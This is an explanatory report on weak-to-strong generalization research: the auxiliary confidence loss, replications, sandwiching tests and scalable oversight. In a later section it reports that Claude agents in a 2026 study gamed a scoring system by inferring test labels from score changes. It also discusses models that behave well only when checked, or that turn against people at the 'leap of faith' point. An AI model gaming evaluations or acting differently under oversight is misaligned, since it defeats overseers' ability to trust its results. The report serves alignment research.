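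Whether learning the mixture of good and bad behaviour does any harm depends on how people use the student. If they always take its most probable answer, as in Yudkowsky's example, a student that has learned the mixture perfectly will behave well every time. If they sample its answers at random, it will misbehave about one time in ten. But taking the most probable answer won't help if the bad behaviour is concentrated on particular questions, where it may be the most probable answer.

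To prevent imitation, the author suggested changing how much the student learns from each label. In an ordinary Bayesian update, a learner treats an observation as certain and rules out everything inconsistent with it. With "virtual evidence", an observation only changes the odds. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 67% to 80%.

Doubling the odds for every label would only delay the problem, since ten labels in the same direction would multiply the odds by 1,024. The author therefore wanted each additional label to count for much less than the one before, so that the supervisor's total influence stayed below a fixed limit. For instance, the first label could double the odds, the second could multiply them by the square root of two, the third by the fourth root of two, and so on. Together, any number of labels would never multiply the odds by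 more than four.

The essay doesn't say how to measure a label's influence on a neural network, and the author admits in a footnote that the formal details were rushed to meet a midnight deadline. Stopping training early is a crude way to limit the influence of weak labels. It raised PGR in OpenAI's experiments, but the researchers needed correct answers to find the best time to stop.

A cap on how far labels can shift the student's odds is most useful when the student already leans towards the right answer. If its initial odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the truth and labels can shift them by at most a factor of four, wrong labels won't change its answer. If its initial odds are even, the supervisor's label will determine its answer, right or wrong. And if it starts at 10 to 1 in favour of something false, the same cap will prevent people from correcting it.

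## What does the auxiliary confidence loss show?

The cap on label influence in the November 2025 essay would prevent many wrong labels from outweighing a student's existing tendency towards the truth. Burns and colleagues had tried something similar two years earlier. Their auxiliary confidence loss mixes each weak label with the student's own current answer, so the student can keep disagreeing with the label. This greatly raised PGR on language tasks for the largest students. But the loss depends on the student's answers being mostly right, and in one later test it left a student less accurate than its supervisor.

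### The formula

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy (CE). If the label is "yes", the cross-entropy is 0.22 when the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2.

Plain finetuning uses the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second term:

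loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

The student's "own answer" is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on that answer. Burns and colleagues increased α steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Presumably this lets the student learn the task from the labels before it starts reinforcing its own answers.

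The cutoff for rounding is set separately for each batch of 32 training examples, rather than fixed at 0.5, so that the half with the highest probabilities count as "yes" and the other half as "no". The researchers had balanced their datasets, so about half the correct answers were "yes". Without a rule like this, a student could reduce the added term by assigning "yes" a higher and higher probability on every example. The rule made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few.

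### A worked example

The formula is mathematically the same as training on a single blended label:

blended label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Suppose α is 0.75, the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the weak label is 0, a firm "no". If 0.8 is in the top half of the batch, the student's own answer counts as 1. The blended label is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Training pulls the student from 0.8 towards 0.75, so it still answers "yes".

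If α is zero, training pulls the student all the way towards 0, and it will eventually switch to "no". The pull is also much stronger, because with cross-entropy its strength depends on the gap between the prediction and the label. That gap is 0.8 when α is zero and 0.05 with the confidence loss.

The loss also changes what happens when student and supervisor agree. If the student predicts 0.8 and the weak label is 0.7, plain finetuning lowers the student's confidence towards 0.7. The confidence loss raises it towards the blended label of 0.925.

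Once α reaches 0.5, the blended label can't fall on the opposite side of 50% from the student's own answer. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. Answers can still change after that, because training on one example affects predictions about others and an example's rank in its batch can shift. But the weak supervisor's labels are most likely to correct the student early in training.

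### Results on language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the 22 datasets, students recovered almost the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

The gain came mainly from students copying fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, students gave the correct answer more often than they gave their supervisor's answer. The loss also reduced the damage from training too long. For the largest gaps between supervisor and student, stopping training at the best point, rather than when the student best matched the weak labels, raised PGR by 15 points with plain finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

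Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. This makes sense because the loss reinforces a student's own answers, which helps little when the student is barely better than its supervisor. The loss also helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

These results support the idea that weak labels only need to elicit capabilities a student model already has. The loss gives the student no new information about the questions, so the large student must already have been capable of much better answers than plain finetuning produced.

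### What "close to GPT-3.5-level" covers

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, GPT-4 trained with this loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor can "recover close to GPT-3.5-level performance on NLP tasks". The NLP (natural language processing) tasks are the 22 yes-or-no datasets, on which the student was nearly as accurate as a model of roughly GPT-3.5's ability. The claim doesn't cover writing, conversation or coding, which people associate with GPT-3.5. It also describes the most favourable case for the loss, a very large student with a very weak supervisor.

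Burns and colleagues publish no scores for the auxiliary confidence loss on chess or reward modelling. Their best chess results came from bootstrapping, and their best reward modelling results came from extra training on the conversations.

The formula doesn't suit chess, because the student has to write out one of many possible moves and there is no natural half of the batch to call "yes". Burns and colleagues say that their balancing rule is only practical for tasks with few possible answers. Choosing the better of two replies has only two, so it is less clear why the loss wasn't the best method for reward models. The students' own judgements may have been too poor to be worth reinforcing, since even the best reward models were only about 72% accurate.

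Open-ended writing raises the same difficulty as chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used the confidence loss as a comparison in its classification experiments but considered it inapplicable to training a model to write preferred replies. Burns and colleagues had also tried a version that might be easier to adapt. It multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the student gives "yes" 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3, the new label is 0.63, which still favors the student's answer. If the supervisor gives it only 0.1, the label falls to 0.31, which pushes the student toward "no". This version beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main one.

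### Rounding off the teacher

Forum readers said little about the loss. The reader who called the work a "good paper" compared the loss to a human student who thinks "Ah yes, I know what you're doing" and rounds the teacher off to the nearest concept the student is confident in, but added that it wasn't clear how good this intuition was.

The comparison fits the timing well, because the student first learns roughly what the task is from the labels and then becomes more confident in its own version of it. It also fits the finding that the student copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

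It fits less well because the student doesn't have to be confident beforehand. A prediction that barely makes the top half of the batch counts as a full "yes", just like a prediction of 0.99, so the loss creates confidence as well as using existing confidence. The loss also works on one answer at a time. If the student ends up following a single clear concept, that is because its network treats related questions alike.

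In the November 2025 essay's example, the student behaves well only because it can't represent the supervisor's mixture of good and bad behaviour. The confidence loss could produce the same outcome in a student that can represent the mixture, by penalizing it for staying undecided.

The 60-second summary explains the loss more simply, as telling the model to be more confident. This is accurate but doesn't mention that the student becomes more confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. The summary also says the loss improved generalization "in many domains". Burns and colleagues report improvements on many datasets, but all were language tasks.

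### Becoming surer of a mistake

The added term strengthens whichever concept the student is already using, whether or not the student's answers are right. That concept will often be the one its network represents most prominently. Suppose a student reviewing programs for security starts by treating tidy code as safe. If the weak labels don't correct this early in training, the loss will make the student more certain that tidy code is safe.

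That concept could even be the label the supervisor would give, which may be why the loss helped so little when the researchers wrote the weak label into each question. The student probably learned to copy the label during the first part of training, so its own answers were the supervisor's and both parts of the loss rewarded copying.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* gives more direct evidence that confidence can favour the wrong concept. It tests several ways of getting a model to judge statements without labels for the task. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern in the network that gives confident and opposite answers when the same claim is marked true and marked false. The researchers applied the methods to political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well when the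 question was about leaning and badly when it was about accuracy, because leaning was the more prominent feature.

Weak labels should help here because political leaning and accuracy were uncorrelated in that dataset. A student that sorted statements by leaning would match the correct answers only about half the time, so training on labels that were 70% accurate would penalize sorting that way, provided the label errors didn't follow political lines. If the supervisor also judged statements partly by their politics, its labels would discourage this much less.

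Trusting a student's confidence can also correct a bias. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied misleading clues such as the background of a photograph. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the scenery instead of the animal. They found that weak-to-strong generalization could fail when the supervisor's and student's training data contained very different proportions of unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert. They then retrained the student on only the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results across 10 pairs of models.

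In the theory behind that method, the strong model separates the animal from its background better than the weak model does, so the strong model's confidence is a better guide than the weak model's labels. People supervising a superhuman model would need some reason to believe that its confidence was also a better guide than their own labels on whatever they wanted it to judge.

The rounding rule creates another problem when one answer is rare. If one program in a hundred is malicious, treating half of each batch as malicious would teach the student to raise many false alarms. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions, but a weak supervisor may not know how common malicious code is. They reported negative results for some simpler confidence losses when one answer was much more common.

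Some questions also have no definite answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes* tested methods on a mix of maths solutions and political opinions. The hope was that models would score the maths solutions confidently and give the opinions a middling score, but none of the methods achieved this reliably. The confidence loss would make it even harder, since it pushes every prediction towards 0 or 1.

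### EleutherAI's replication

In 2024, EleutherAI tested the confidence loss, which it calls the log-confidence loss, and several alternatives, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. With α set to 0.5, the log-confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets.

If the loss made no difference, it would do better on at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests, which accounted for the size of each difference, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 (researchers often require 0.05 or less). The five datasets on which the loss did worse must therefore have included some of the larger differences. EleutherAI concluded that the loss might help slightly at this scale, but the evidence was weak.

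This doesn't contradict the OpenAI results, which also showed little effect from the loss for models like EleutherAI's. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that computing power rises with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, the student used about 250 times as much computing power as its supervisor, compared with about ten million times as much at the widest gap in the OpenAI study.

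None of EleutherAI's other methods worked consistently:

- **Entropy loss:** this penalises uncertainty without first rounding the student's answer to 0 or 1.
- **Confidence window:** the student trains only on examples it is unsure about.
- **Relabelling by the student:** the trained student writes new labels for a fresh copy of itself, and the group repeats the process.
- **Probes:** the group used probes of the strong model to answer the questions directly, to replace the weak labels or to discard suspicious ones.

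The entropy loss is the alternative most similar to the confidence loss, which rounds the student's prediction to "yes" or "no". They differ most when the student is nearly undecided. Both push the student towards "yes" about equally hard when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, but at 0.55 the confidence loss pushes about nine times harder. Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy loss, and it generally did less well than the confidence loss when they finetuned the whole model.

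EleutherAI noticed that repeated relabelling carries the danger described above. It expected that a student would, after many rounds, converge on whatever was most salient to the student, whether or not that was related to the original task.

Despite the weak evidence, the confidence loss became a common default. EleutherAI used it in its other experiments unless otherwise noted, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* used it for all 12 of its model pairs.

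### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares several losses on three of the OpenAI paper's datasets: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a passage). The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The table gives PGR.

| Supervisor and dataset | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL loss | Selective method |
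|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

On BoolQ, the effect of the confidence loss depended on how accurate the student was without it. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, plain finetuning brought the student to only 65.9% accuracy, and adding the loss reduced this to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. With the better supervisor, the loss improved the student from 80.9% to 82.5%. The likely reason is that GPT-2's labels left the student wrong too often, and the loss then reinforced its mistakes. CosmosQA fits this explanation less well, because the loss brought no gain there with the better supervisor.

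The selective method uses the strong model's answers only on some questions, instead of giving them the same weight everywhere. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the classifier gave a probability above 80%, they used the strong model's answer as the label. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This was the best method in all six comparisons, but it had an advantage, because the researchers trained the classifier using correct answers from another dataset. For the method to help with questions people can't answer, the classifier would have to remain reliable on those questions.

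The reverse KL loss in the table also improved on plain finetuning every time, and it did better than the confidence loss on BoolQ and CosmosQA but worse on SciQ. It belongs to a family of losses that swap the roles of the student's prediction and the label. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loss, reverse cross-entropy, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. If a weak label is 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 0.5, even if the student was rightly sure of its answer. Reverse cross-entropy doesn't pull the student in either direction, so an uncertain supervisor can't make it uncertain. If the label is 0.7, reverse cross-entropy pushes the student towards a confident "yes".

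Xu and colleagues' theory suggests that more confident predictions make weak-to-strong generalization more likely, and combining reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved their students. This supports part of the reasoning behind OpenAI's loss. But reverse cross-entropy makes the student more confident in the supervisor's answer, while OpenAI's loss makes it more confident in its own. Confidence can therefore help even without encouraging the student to disagree with its supervisor, and reverse cross-entropy may be safer when the student's own answers are poor.

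On chat preferences, where OpenAI's plain finetuning had done worst, Wen and colleagues' 2026 study hand-tuned four earlier methods, not including the auxiliary confidence loss. However, several methods that their Claude agents invented use confidence, usually along with some other check.

One method reached a PGR of 93%. It shows the student two replies in both orders and multiplies the student's confidence by a score for consistency. A student that gives the same reply a 90% chance of being better in both orders scores 0.8, while an equally confident student that always favors whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16. Another method, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable each weak label is and relies more on the strong model's own preference when the label looks doubtful. The researchers tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4, where it brought no clear gain.

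The consistency check can catch a student that is confident for a bad reason only if that reason makes its answers change when the replies swap places, so it would miss a student that always prefers the longer reply.

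## How could anyone tell that the method worked on tasks people cannot check?

Researchers can discover that a confident student model was wrong, or that a consistent one merely rated long replies higher, because they have the correct answers. A developer training a superhuman model on tasks people can't check wouldn't have those answers.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike admitted that using the method on tasks people cannot check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". Developers might have plenty of results from other settings, and they might be able to check a few cases at enormous expense, but otherwise they would be trusting the student model. Leike added that a superhuman model would probably recognise when developers were taking this leap, which makes it a natural point for the model to turn against people.

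Suppose people label 100 programs as safe or unsafe and get 70 right, and the student disagrees with their labels on 20. If the student is right about all 20, it scores 90 and the method has worked very well. If it is wrong about all 20, it scores 50, which is no better than guessing. The developer sees the same 20 disagreements in both cases. Investigating a few would help, as long as the ones people can investigate are typical of the rest.

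Leike wrote that he wasn't a fan of taking the leap. Mowshowitz appreciated him raising the problem, and expected the techniques to fail visibly, not only in hidden ways, if researchers set up the experiments correctly. He thought there were good ways to limit the abilities of the people giving feedback, so that failures would show up while someone else could still confirm them.

### Testing on subjects where experts have the answers

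A sandwiching test uses a model whose ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of a group of experts. The supervisors try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help. Comparing those answers with the experts' answers then shows how well the supervisors did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Participants answered questions about a story before a timer ran out. They could use an AI assistant however they liked, including asking it for quotations, the best arguments for and against each answer, or criticism of its own earlier replies. The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments have a similar structure, but a small model is the supervisor and the datasets' correct answers replace the experts.

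The long comment on Mowshowitz's roundup proposed running such tests directly on the models developers are worried about. The commenter was probably Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The saved copy omits the name, but Greenblatt (2023) published the follow-up the commenter was planning, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*.

The commenter suggested, for example, that developers who want a model to do theoretical alignment research could first try their training method on string theory. They would train the model without help from string theorists, then ask string theorists to check whether it could reproduce important results.

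This would greatly reduce how far developers had to extrapolate. The 2023 results have to carry over from GPT-4 to a far more capable model, whereas the string theory results would come from the model developers planned to use and would only have to carry over to a similar subject. Developers could also use these tests to make detailed choices, such as how much weight the confidence loss should give to the student's own answers. They would choose these settings on some subjects and test them on others, to avoid settings that happen to suit one subject. The commenter thought this was particularly important for methods that retrain the whole model.

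Pretraining leakage is a problem here too. Large models have probably been trained on a lot of published string theory, so a model that reproduces a famous result may just have memorized it. The experts would need some unpublished results.

### The limits of comparable subjects

The commenter was reasonably optimistic about finding similar subjects for models up to a "moderately superhuman" level. Beyond that, no expert would be able to grade the work. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that this would become a serious problem for AI more than three standard deviations smarter than the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann.

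A model trained on subjects that experts can grade could also learn to predict what people would conclude after seeing all the evidence they had held back, rather than learn to give the right answer. In string theory, the two are the same whenever the experts are right, so the model would keep passing tests. It would then fail on the subject developers cared about, where people would reach the wrong conclusion. The commenter thought this was especially likely if the experts made mistakes that the model could predict. Mowshowitz had the same worry about models learning what the grading system rewards.

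The danger is greater when developers train the model on the experts' answers than when they use those answers only to choose a method. Picking the best of 16 methods by their scores uses at most four bits of information about the correct answers, while training can use thousands of labels. Because comparing methods involves much less searching, the commenter expected that developers who only compare them could avoid the problem.

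That was a fair assumption in 2023, when people did the searching. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, nine Claude agents spent 800 hours in total looking for better methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

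Wen and colleagues had also included test questions that differed from the training data, but these didn't expose every shortcut. On the coding task, one agent grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Methods that exploited patterns like this in maths and code still did well on the different questions. The researchers recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. The agents' best method for chat preferences also worked on maths and code, but the one that relied on the strong model's unaided answers did not. A good score on one subject therefore doesn't show that a method will work on others.

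Developers can sometimes also hold back evidence about the real task. The commenter imagined having five separate measurements of the same outcome and keeping some for testing. If a model does well on the measurements used in training and badly on the others, it has probably learned to influence the ones it was trained on. But if developers then train on the held-back measurements, they can no longer rely on them, because the model could learn to influence those too.

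Both the commenter and Ansh Radhakrishnan acknowledged that none of these tests can rule out that a model behaves well only when people can check its work.

### Moving between subjects instead of from easy to hard

Radhakrishnan gave a more general argument for training on subjects that experts can judge. People can do some tasks, can evaluate but not do others, and can neither do nor evaluate the rest. It is natural to think of these three groups as increasingly difficult, and to hope that a model trained on the easy tasks will generalize to the hard ones.

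Radhakrishnan doubted that the order is right. Designing secure cryptography might be as hard as making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at judging cryptography only because they have put far more work into it. If so, developers could give a model strong supervision on cryptography and hope it generalizes to AI safety. Both fields also have to deal with an adversary looking for weaknesses.

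This would avoid generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones, which went badly in OpenAI's chess tests, where training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones. Radhakrishnan thought this approach would probably be easier, and quite likely enough to solve most of the problems on the way to safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform society). Developers would eventually have to rely on easy-to-hard generalization too, but perhaps only after AI had already contributed a great deal of safety research.

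Much depends on how similar the subjects are. Radhakrishnan expected going from cryptography to AI safety to be like moving to another branch of computer science. Going from cryptography to population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, would probably be harder than going from easy tasks to hard ones. Radhakrishnan also admitted knowing little about cryptography. Even experts can believe for years that a design is secure before someone breaks it, so their answers are less reliable than an answer key.

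People have also had the chance to find and correct mistakes in subjects that experts can judge, so a model's pretraining data will contain better work on them than on a target subject where mistakes go unnoticed. A model might do well on cryptography partly for that reason. The string theory commenter thought developers should still do some training on easy cases from the target subject, because otherwise the model might not generalize to it at all. In practice, developers would probably need some of both kinds of generalization.

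### Evidence without experts

By July 2024, Leike was looking for tests that don't need experts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave that month, he described the two usual ways to measure progress: sandwiching, which relies on experts to check the results, and seeing what happens, for example by running a program. He said neither will scale, because at some point there won't be anyone more knowledgeable to hire, and nobody would want to find out whether an AI's plan harms people by carrying it out.

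He suggested adding a flaw to an AI's answer. The researchers may not know how good the original answer was, but the altered one is very likely worse, so they know which of the two is better. The difficulty is making the added flaws resemble the ones that occur naturally.

An OpenAI experiment he described shows why that matters. Researchers had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, then trained a model to point out flaws. After training, it missed far fewer of the inserted bugs. Leike estimated that the improvement was equivalent to roughly a 30-fold increase in pretraining compute, but the researchers had measured it on the same kind of bugs they used for training. In a harder test, people judged a model's own solutions without running the code. They did better on average with the trained model's criticism, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike's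 verdict was "maybe".

Researchers can also look for contradictions. Leike's 2023 post suggests asking a model the same question in different ways, or comparing its claims with those of a copy trained on human labels with weak-to-strong methods. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so researchers can detect an error without knowing the correct answer.

Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence. The instructions in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* warned participants that their assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself and, after one mistake, would often adjust its later replies to fit, so they were better off resetting the conversation several times. Mowshowitz agreed that consistency is often easier to check than truth. But he thought that developers who kept selecting models that passed consistency checks would also be selecting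 for ways to pass without being right.

### Combining it with scalable oversight

Scalable oversight would leave fewer tasks that people can't check. Radhakrishnan thought researchers should judge it and weak-to-strong generalization by the same tests, because both end with a model whose answers someone can grade. Researchers would withhold the correct answers for a subject, then do whatever they could to get a high score with each method. If a small model stands in for people, only that model may learn from correct labels. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison by calculating PGR both for training on weak labels and for a method in which the strong model learns to write criticism that helps the weak one judge answers.

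The comparison is less fair to scalable oversight if the supervisor is a very small model. A person might understand a good criticism and change their mind, while a model with half a billion parameters might benefit little from it. A low score could then be due more to the choice of supervisor than to the method.

Leike thought either approach could solve the whole problem if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. His post lists eight combinations, which serve three purposes.

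Some proposals use scalable oversight to produce better labels and weak-to-strong methods to learn from them. One is much like Radhakrishnan's suggestion of training a reward model on comparisons people make with AI help. In another, people split a big task into pieces until they can't split it further, and a reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods evaluates those pieces.

Developers could also divide up the tasks, using scalable oversight wherever it works and relying on generalization for the rest. The remaining tasks might include those where judging an answer is as hard as producing one, those with very few labels, or those involving unfamiliar situations that arise after the model's release.

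The combinations that rely least on unverified trust use one approach to check the other. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods. Or they could train the model with weak-to-strong methods, then ask people with AI assistance to look for problems. If the two approaches disagree, developers know to investigate.

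Agreement between the two checks is stronger evidence if they make different mistakes. If each misses one bad answer in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. Both would probably rely on judgements from similar people and on models with similar pretraining, so the share that both miss is likely to be between one in a hundred and one in ten.

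Leike also roughly estimated how much of the gap in computing power mentioned in Appendix G, four orders of magnitude, each part might cover. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one, and judging work being easier than doing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two. He had some evidence from InstructGPT for how much easier judging is, since the contractors could judge answers from models two to three orders of magnitude beyond those that matched their own writing.

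He described the numbers as mostly illustrative. Mowshowitz thought they showed "extraordinary (unjustified) faith" in scaling laws, the regular relationships between computation and performance. He also rejected the claim that judging is easier than doing, though he admitted he hadn't found a convincing way to explain why. If he is right, scalable oversight would have to accomplish more, and without the advantage that makes it promising, that judging is easier than doing.

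Most of the combinations need a reward model that stays accurate while another model trains against it. Leike noted that his team hadn't studied this. An ordinary sandwiching test wouldn't show whether the reward model stays accurate, because it could do well on a fixed set of answers and still give high scores to the unusual ones that the other model discovers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, similarly notes that a higher score on held-out questions shows that a model has become more capable, but not that the reward used to train it still matched what people wanted. Researchers would have to test the reward model again on the trained model's own answers.

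### Is weak-to-strong generalization a technique?

When the user "cloud" asked this in January 2025, they were partly complaining about these combinations. In some of them, "weak-to-strong generalization" seemed to mean only the hope that a powerful model would learn the right thing from imperfect labels. The user gave Leike's "leap of faith" as an example.

The user also thought that contrasting weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight was a category mistake. Some researchers define scalable oversight broadly, as getting good behaviour from an AI when people have only a limited ability to judge it. By that definition, any method that makes a student model generalize correctly from flawed labels is a form of scalable oversight, and the two-model experiment is a small-scale version of the problem. The contrast only makes sense under a narrower definition, such as Radhakrishnan's,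 in which scalable oversight means improving the supervision.

In his answer, Charlie Steiner also used the broad definition. He considered weak-to-strong generalization a research area and a phenomenon within scalable oversight, but not specific enough to be a technique.

Other descriptions are just as varied. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues called the work "a new research direction". *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) calls it an "empirical verification framework" for alignment techniques. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists it as a research agenda with an estimated 2 to 20 full-time workers. The agenda's aims include measuring where weak oversight fails, and the first paper listed under it is about scaling laws for scalable oversight.

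The choice of meaning matters because each one needs different evidence:

| Meaning | A good result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A phenomenon | A student does better than its supervisor | The effect occurs with these models, labels and tasks |
| A technique | A specific method beats the alternatives on several new subjects | Developers have reason to try the method on similar subjects |
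| A model of the problem | Methods that work with small supervisors also work with people | Cheap experiments can help researchers choose methods for people to use |

A PGR of 80% on one dataset is good evidence only for the first of these, and most of the 2023 results are of this kind. The confidence loss is at least partly a technique in Steiner's sense, since anyone can write down how the student uses the labels. A sandwiching test on string theory would be a fair way to judge it. But even a very good result wouldn't show that small models are reliable substitutes for people, because the test wouldn't compare the two.

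Research on scalable oversight provides a little evidence for that substitution. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment on primary-school maths problems. Two models learned to write solutions that a small model would accept, one writing correct solutions and the other wrong ones, while the small model learned to tell them apart. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the training went on, people judged more accurately and took less time. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions.

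Leike hadn't expected the benefit to carry over from a small model to people, and the result made him much keener on using small models in such experiments. But the problems were easy, and the people only read solutions. Nobody trained a strong model on their labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model would treat human mistakes the same way as a small model's.

If the experiment is a model of the problem, the weak model writes the labels only because it represents people, which also answers the user's question about why a weak model should write them. A developer who replaced the weak model with people would have no reason to expect the same PGR (performance gap recovered) until someone had tried both on a subject with known answers.

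## What did the authors answer, before and after the Superalignment team dissolved?

When "cloud" asked on LessWrong why a weak model should write the labels, Collin Burns had answered the question eleven months earlier, in an online talk in February 2024. He said that the weak supervisor would eventually be people. "You could do a weak model if you wanted to", he added, but he guessed that people would be better.

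But he was speaking to OpenAI's own online community, not to the forums. The paper's twelve authors mostly discussed objections outside LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and mostly before OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. None of the comments found in the forum threads about the paper is certainly by an author.

| Date | Place | Who replied | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Under Gao's announcement | Unknown | One sentence of ten words |
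| December 2023 | Twitter | Leike, to Yudkowsky | One word |
| December 2023 | Leike's blog | Leike | A follow-up post of well over a thousand words |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's online talk | Burns and Izmailov | About 40 minutes of questions |
| By November 2025 | Private contact | An unnamed author | One remark, reported by someone else |

### December 2023

The full reply about Appendix G is "You might find Appendix G in the paper worth reading." The saved copies don't show who wrote it. Gao is the obvious candidate because he posted the announcement, and Leike also referred readers to Appendix G in a footnote to his blog post. But anyone who had read the paper could have written it.

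The reply reasonably answered part of the comment above it, but it didn't help with the commenter's main proposal, to give the model plain instructions. I found no reply from an author to the other comments in the two December threads, including those about pretraining leakage and philosophy.

Leike replied "Yes" to Yudkowsky on Twitter, confirming that the students were pretrained models. Yudkowsky then remarked that the main result was obvious. Mowshowitz's roundup includes no answer to that remark, though Leike may have given one.

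Leike's blog post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, is the longest thing any of the authors wrote in the weeks after the release. He thanked Wu, Burns, Gao and Sutskever, all co-authors on the paper, for discussions and feedback. He credited Burns with proposing the approach and said he probably wouldn't have come up with it himself.

The saved copy of the post has two comments. One reader asked Leike whether teaching a model values such as equality and justice was the same kind of problem as teaching it to be truthful, and whether the method worked for values too. The question is close to the forum objection that poor judgement and different values can produce the same wrong labels. No reply from Leike was found.

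### The February 2024 talk

OpenAI (2024) scheduled 40 minutes for Burns and Izmailov to present the paper on 23 February and another 40 for questions, which came from the host and four audience members. None of them mentioned the LessWrong threads, but several raised similar concerns.

One commenter thought that weak teachers would eventually have nothing more to teach a strong student, and that larger models would give bad actors more opportunities to slip in dangerous code. Izmailov disagreed with the first point, because people would only need to draw out what the model had learned in pretraining. He accepted that human feedback might leave some things unclear, such as what counts as a harmful action. Burns added that a model that is lying should know it is lying, so the aim is to get it to say so.

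The authors agreed that the supervisor only elicits what the student knows, which is their clearest public answer to the first half of the leakage objection. Nobody asked about the second half, whether the student had learned its skills from human examples.

An engineer from Nvidia asked whether much more weakly labelled data could push PGR above 100%. Izmailov said this should only happen through noise. He mentioned one situation they had not studied, in which developers have correct labels for perhaps 1% of the examples and weak labels for far more. The strong ceiling would then come from a model trained on very little data, and a model trained on the weak labels might beat it.

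He also argued that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation, because the large student model's architecture contains the smaller model's, and with enough training the student should find that part. The objection about copying mistakes got the most direct answer of all the forum objections.

The concern about the confidence loss got less of an answer. A third questioner worried that the loss encourages a strong model to put its own intuition first, and asked what this meant for passing on good behaviour from a weaker model. Burns explained that the supervisors would eventually be people, then asked to be reminded of the other questions. The questioner then asked which tasks the team wanted to try, and nobody returned to the loss. Izmailov had said earlier in the talk that the loss gave negative results on two or three of the 22 language datasets.

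Burns gave much the same examples of tasks as the paper's Appendix G. He thought success on one of them could be enough for alignment "in some sense", and that experiments should decide which one to build on.

The last questioner asked about scalable oversight. Burns said it might solve two thirds of the problem and weak-to-strong generalization the rest, or the other way round. He added that developers might need scalable oversight to validate the results of weak-to-strong training, which partly answers the question of how anyone could tell whether the method had worked. In the presentation he had called this "a complicated question" that needed better measurements and more science.

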